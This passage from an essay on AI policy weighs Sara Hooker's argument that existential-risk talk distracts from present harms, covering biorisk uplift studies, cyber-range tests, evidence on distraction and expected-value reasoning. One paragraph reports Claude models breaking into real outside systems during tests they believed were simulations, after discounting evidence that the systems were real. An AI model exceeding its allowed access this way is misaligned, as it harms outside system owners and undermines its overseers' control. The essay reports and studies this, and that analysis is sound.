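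The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI answered difficult biology questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The groups were small, with ten people on the written tests and 47 on the programming ones. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, similarly mentions that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties before anyone knew whether it could help a beginner do laboratory work.

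One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain only by doing. If so, better chatbots won't help novices much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so part of the apparent skill barrier was bad instructions and is disappearing. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk and so has its own reasons to take the danger seriously. Repeating the trial with current models would provide stronger evidence than either article.

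The review's second conclusion is also weaker now. It relied partly on the specialized tools being hard to use, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly run some of these tools by themselves. That makes the tools usable by more people and lets experts test many more designs.

### Developers' ratings and real cases

The companies' risk ratings rose over the same period. OpenAI rated its risk in this area as medium in February 2025, and in April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues, who report these ratings, concluded in June that the evidence on weapons risks had grown. Bommasani and Anka Reuel, another contributor to the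 California report, had both co-written the biorisk review with Hooker. When Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) presented the review at a conference that month, its abstract still described the risk as not immediate.

OpenAI again used the phrase "on the cusp" for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 under ASL-3, saying that it did not believe the model needed the next level but was not sure how uplift on a test carries over to the real world. These ratings show growing concern among people who know the models well, but a company that says "we cannot rule it out" is saying that it does not know, and it can raise its safeguards without having measured any increase in danger.

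In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five. The cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But they involve trained scientists, while the trials above tested beginners, and most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people than novices.

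Even a perfect trial would not show how large the risk is. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly the number of people who try multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely and nobody new tries, the expected number rises by 40%, but we don't know how many attacks that adds because we don't know the starting number. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to learn from, a researcher told Transformer. The United States trains nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and medicine every year and almost none of them attack anyone, which suggests that a lack of motive prevents more attacks than a lack of skill.

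Hooker's 2024 position on biorisk was reasonable for the models of that year but is too relaxed for those of 2026. Her demand for better tests has held up better than her doubts about the danger. The California report argues, against Hooker, that policy needn't wait for observed harm, because people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. Physicists can predict this from a reliable theory of bombs, but biologists have no such theory of what a novice can do with a chatbot, so researchers have to run trials to find out.

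### Which speculative risks can now be measured?

Hooker's essay listed cyberattacks and loss of control among the unknown risks, and researchers can now measure parts of both. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

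Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations. The company judged that the models recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, and it found no attempt to hide what they did.

These results justify spending more on cyber risk by Hooker's standard, because they replace a guess about one step of a threat model with an observation. They don't give a probability of extinction. The institute measured how often a model succeeds at one task under conditions its testers chose, and Anthropic described four failures that people noticed and stopped. Estimating the probability of extinction would also require estimating how likely it is that a model or its user aims at something so destructive, that the attack gets past active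 defenders, that the damage spreads beyond computers and threatens the survival of people everywhere, and that nobody stops it. No one has observed cases from which to estimate those later steps, so even if the first step were certain to succeed, the probability of the whole chain could be close to zero or uncomfortably high.

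## How have safety-focused researchers answered the claim of distraction?

No safety-focused researcher seems to have answered Hooker by name on distraction, though some have on compute thresholds. The most direct reply on thresholds is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), in which Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell cite her essay. They agree that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can test models well themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on her essay to explain why fixed thresholds go out of date, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites her view as one side of an unsettled dispute over thresholds.

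The replies on distraction address critics in general. Most respond to a wave of criticism in 2023 from critics including AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru, Hooker's colleague Aidan Gomez, and a *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hooker asks for less than the editorial did, since she wants existential risk to get a smaller share of attention but still some. A reply can therefore refute the editorial without refuting her claim.

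### Shared causes and shared remedies

One reply is that governments can deal with present and future harms from AI together, often by the same measures. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, argue in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the two kinds of harm have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended. In their example, an algorithm that was supposed to give hospital patients care according to need used past spending to measure need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Another cause is pressure to deploy systems quickly with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority, relying on AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding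 large repayments.

Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI labs, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, including model registration, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which a government could adopt regardless of which AI risk it fears most. Most are "process" rules, which govern how developers work, rather than "substantive" rules, which limit what they may do with their systems. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance about a risk can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because registers and reports reduce that ignorance. Such rules would partly meet Hooker's demand for evidence, at fairly low cost.

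Government AI safety institutes have also worked on Hooker's own subject. They were among the offices that tested two models in ten languages, which measured part of the language gap.

But the overlap has limits. Testing whether a model will help make a pathogen doesn't show whether it treats job applicants fairly, and the two audits need different tests and often different staff. A register of large models won't produce training text in Amharic. The hospital algorithm could be fixed with a better measure of need, but nobody knows a comparable fix for a system cleverer than its supervisors. Brauner and Chan concede that the work "sometimes differs". Transformer, which defends compute thresholds, also grants that they are poorly suited to addressing racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery.

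Yoshua Bengio gave a blunter version of the reply in a late 2023 interview with Obsolete, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He called the choice between present harms and existential risk "a false argument" and compared it to choosing between cutting carbon emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, when countries have to do both. He had worked on the social effects of AI for eight years, and he thinks the concentration of power contributes to many present harms as well as future ones.

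Bengio's comparison shows that two goals can both be necessary, but they can still compete. A government that subsidizes solar panels and builds sea walls has to divide its budget between them. Bengio said it would be unreasonable to choose one "completely at the expense of the other", and Hooker would agree. She disagrees with people like him about how much each goal should get, and his reply doesn't settle that.

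### Has attention to present harms fallen?

A different reply is that existential risk has not in fact taken anything away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument in two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
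2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". They argue that ChatGPT's success explains investment in AI more simply than talk of extinction does, and that executives had plenty of influence over policy before anyone discussed extinction. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes. The state has since passed SB 53, so the veto is now weaker evidence against the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. A government worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and toxic text from training data, for example, which might do nothing to reduce existential risk.

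This version of the argument differs from Hooker's because she worries about limited money and staff, and none of the four effects in the first premise concerns either. The part of the paper relevant to her argument is its remark that one cause can sometimes gain attention and resources without another losing them. Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis from late 2023 for their evidence, so the two works are not independent findings. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

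The 2023 analysis used five kinds of evidence, starting with policy. President Biden's executive order came five months after the extinction statement and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit is evidence for the distraction claim, since three of its four sessions on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said existing international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

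The analysis then estimated how Google searches for 14 topics changed with searches about existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI. It found no clear effect on ten of them. As interest in existential risk rose, so did searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, both prominent on AI's present harms, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. These effects were all fairly small, and the author admits that other causes probably influenced them. On Twitter, people who campaign about present harms gained followers at least as fast during the surge of interest in extinction as before it.

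Funding comes closest to what Hooker is talking about. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group that studies present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these may have been under consideration before the extinction statement.

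Grants for present harms can also rise while their share of funding falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that present harms and existential risk each receive $10 million one year, then $20 million and $30 million respectively the next. Funding for present harms has doubled, but its share has fallen from 50% to 40%. The analysis gives no figures for spending on existential risk, so it can't rule this out.

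The last kind of evidence was a comparison with environmental policy, where few people complain that climate change distracts from more immediate problems. The author was not convinced, because although air pollution causes a smaller share of deaths worldwide than it did three decades ago, that share might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention.

The author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side, considers each kind of evidence weak but thinks that together they give some reason to doubt the distraction claim. That is fair for 2023, though the evidence covers only the first months after the statement. A better test became possible in 2025, when, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes, governments moved away from existential risk at the AI Action Summit in Paris. If existential risk had been taking staff and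 money from work on present harms, some of both should then have returned to that work. None of the works discussed here checks whether this happened.

### What alarming headlines do to public concern

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In February, participants then said what they thought AI was capable of causing. In May, they judged how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In June,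 they answered all three questions.

The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12* |
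| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, and mostly did not make them less worried about immediate risks. The exception is the 0.42-point fall in May, which is consistent with the distraction claim and only just missed statistical significance. It did not recur in a larger experiment in June. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a small fall in that rating but not one as large as May's. Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

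The paper's title is a little stronger than this. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that people who discuss long-term risks do not "automatically" become less alert to present ones. Some people on the safety side have gone further than the title. The LessWrong forum article *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the experiments to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

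These findings can't show that, because public concern is not the resource Hooker says is scarce. A person can rate two dangers at eight out of ten without giving anything up, but a safety institute or a legislature has to divide limited staff and hearing time between them. Public opinion can influence that division, but slowly and indirectly. The participants also read a handful of headlines once, whereas officials heard about extinction for months from famous scientists and company heads.

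Warnings about extinction may not be distracting the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Critics of the safety movement have complained mainly about its influence on institutions. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, report the complaint that the movement has been better at recruiting students, placing sympathetic people in influential positions and shaping how governments respond. They add that people on the safety side sometimes dispute this imbalance. Researchers could settle much of the dispute over distraction by counting grants, posts and hearing time by subject, before and after 2023.

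### An uncertain probability is not a small one

The third main reply is that nobody knows enough to call the risk of AI escaping human control negligible. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the disputes over resources to disagreement about how likely this is. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will regard almost any spending on it as a distraction.

The philosopher Huw Price answers the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow such a rule when they accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the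 risk at about one in 100. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them.

The shuttle example also illustrates Hooker's point, because the engineers had a threat model. They could name the part at risk, the weather that would damage it and the result. Price replies that even they had no large statistical trials, and that the difference from AI is one of degree. The difference is still large, since the most worrying AI systems don't exist yet and nobody can inspect them.

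Suppose, using invented numbers, that present harms do 1 million units of damage to society a year and that a catastrophe would do 10 billion. The expected yearly loss from the catastrophe is 10 billion multiplied by its yearly probability, which is why the probability matters so much.

| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected yearly loss | Compared with present harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 units | one-hundredth |
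| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 units | equal |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000,000 units | 100 times as large |

Informed people could hold any of these estimates, and moving from the lowest to the highest reverses the ranking. Safety-focused researchers can conclude that an official would have to be almost certain that the people who worry about the catastrophe are wrong in order to ignore it. Suppose the official is 99% confident in the lowest estimate and gives the highest a 1% chance of being right. The average probability is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,900, which makes the catastrophe slightly worse in expectation than the present harm.

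Hooker's side can object that the result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the 1%, which the official made up. Anyone can also enlarge the expected loss by describing a worse catastrophe, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that officials should rely on experts, whose probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reaches human-level intelligence. But the survey only collected opinions, and experts' opinions vary widely. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Geoffrey Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yann LeCun disagree so much that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong.

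Deciding how to spend the money requires knowing how much harm an extra dollar prevents, even if everyone agrees on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose $1 million would reduce present harms by 1%, saving 10,000 units a year. Suppose the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, but safety research is so difficult that $1 million reduces this risk by only one part in 10,000. That also saves 10,000 units a year, so the money does equal good in either place, even though the catastrophe's expected loss is 100 times as large as the present harms. The research would be the better use of the money if it were ten times as effective, and the worse use if it were a tenth as effective. Nobody can yet measure how much a research grant lowers the risk of extinction.

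Casper and colleagues also warn that a strict demand for evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are hard to study or have not happened before, because evidence of them accumulates more slowly. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. The same demand can hurt the causes Hooker cares about. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who dismissed action against AI discrimination because there "hasn't been massive evidence" of it. Subtle bias is hard to detect, and most harms caused by the language gap remain uncounted.

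### Recent arguments for a different balance

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, came close to Hooker's conclusion in a July 2025 article. It argued that policymakers and researchers should give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks, especially as resources were shrinking, but that they would eventually have to face existential risk if companies kept trying to build systems that match or surpass people. It supported continued research into why models don't do what their developers intend, since that might also help with existential risk.

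Unlike Hooker, Brookings based its case on a forecast that there was plenty of time, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That has not held up. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. This removes the article's main reason for waiting, though it doesn't make extinction likely. Brookings returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Is the AI existential threat real*, in which several of its scholars discuss what regulation is needed.

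A newer argument doesn't depend on AI progressing slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of the transformation to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, the most neglected part and say it must become central.

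Investing in resilience avoids some of the argument about probabilities. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is worth having whether the attacker is a teenager, a government or an AI system out of control, so a health ministry can pay for it without agreeing on the odds of extinction. Kapoor and colleagues don't argue that existential risk distracts from present harms, and their portfolio can address both. But resilience does little for someone whose language a model handles badly, and a society can recover only from disasters that leave enough people alive and in control.
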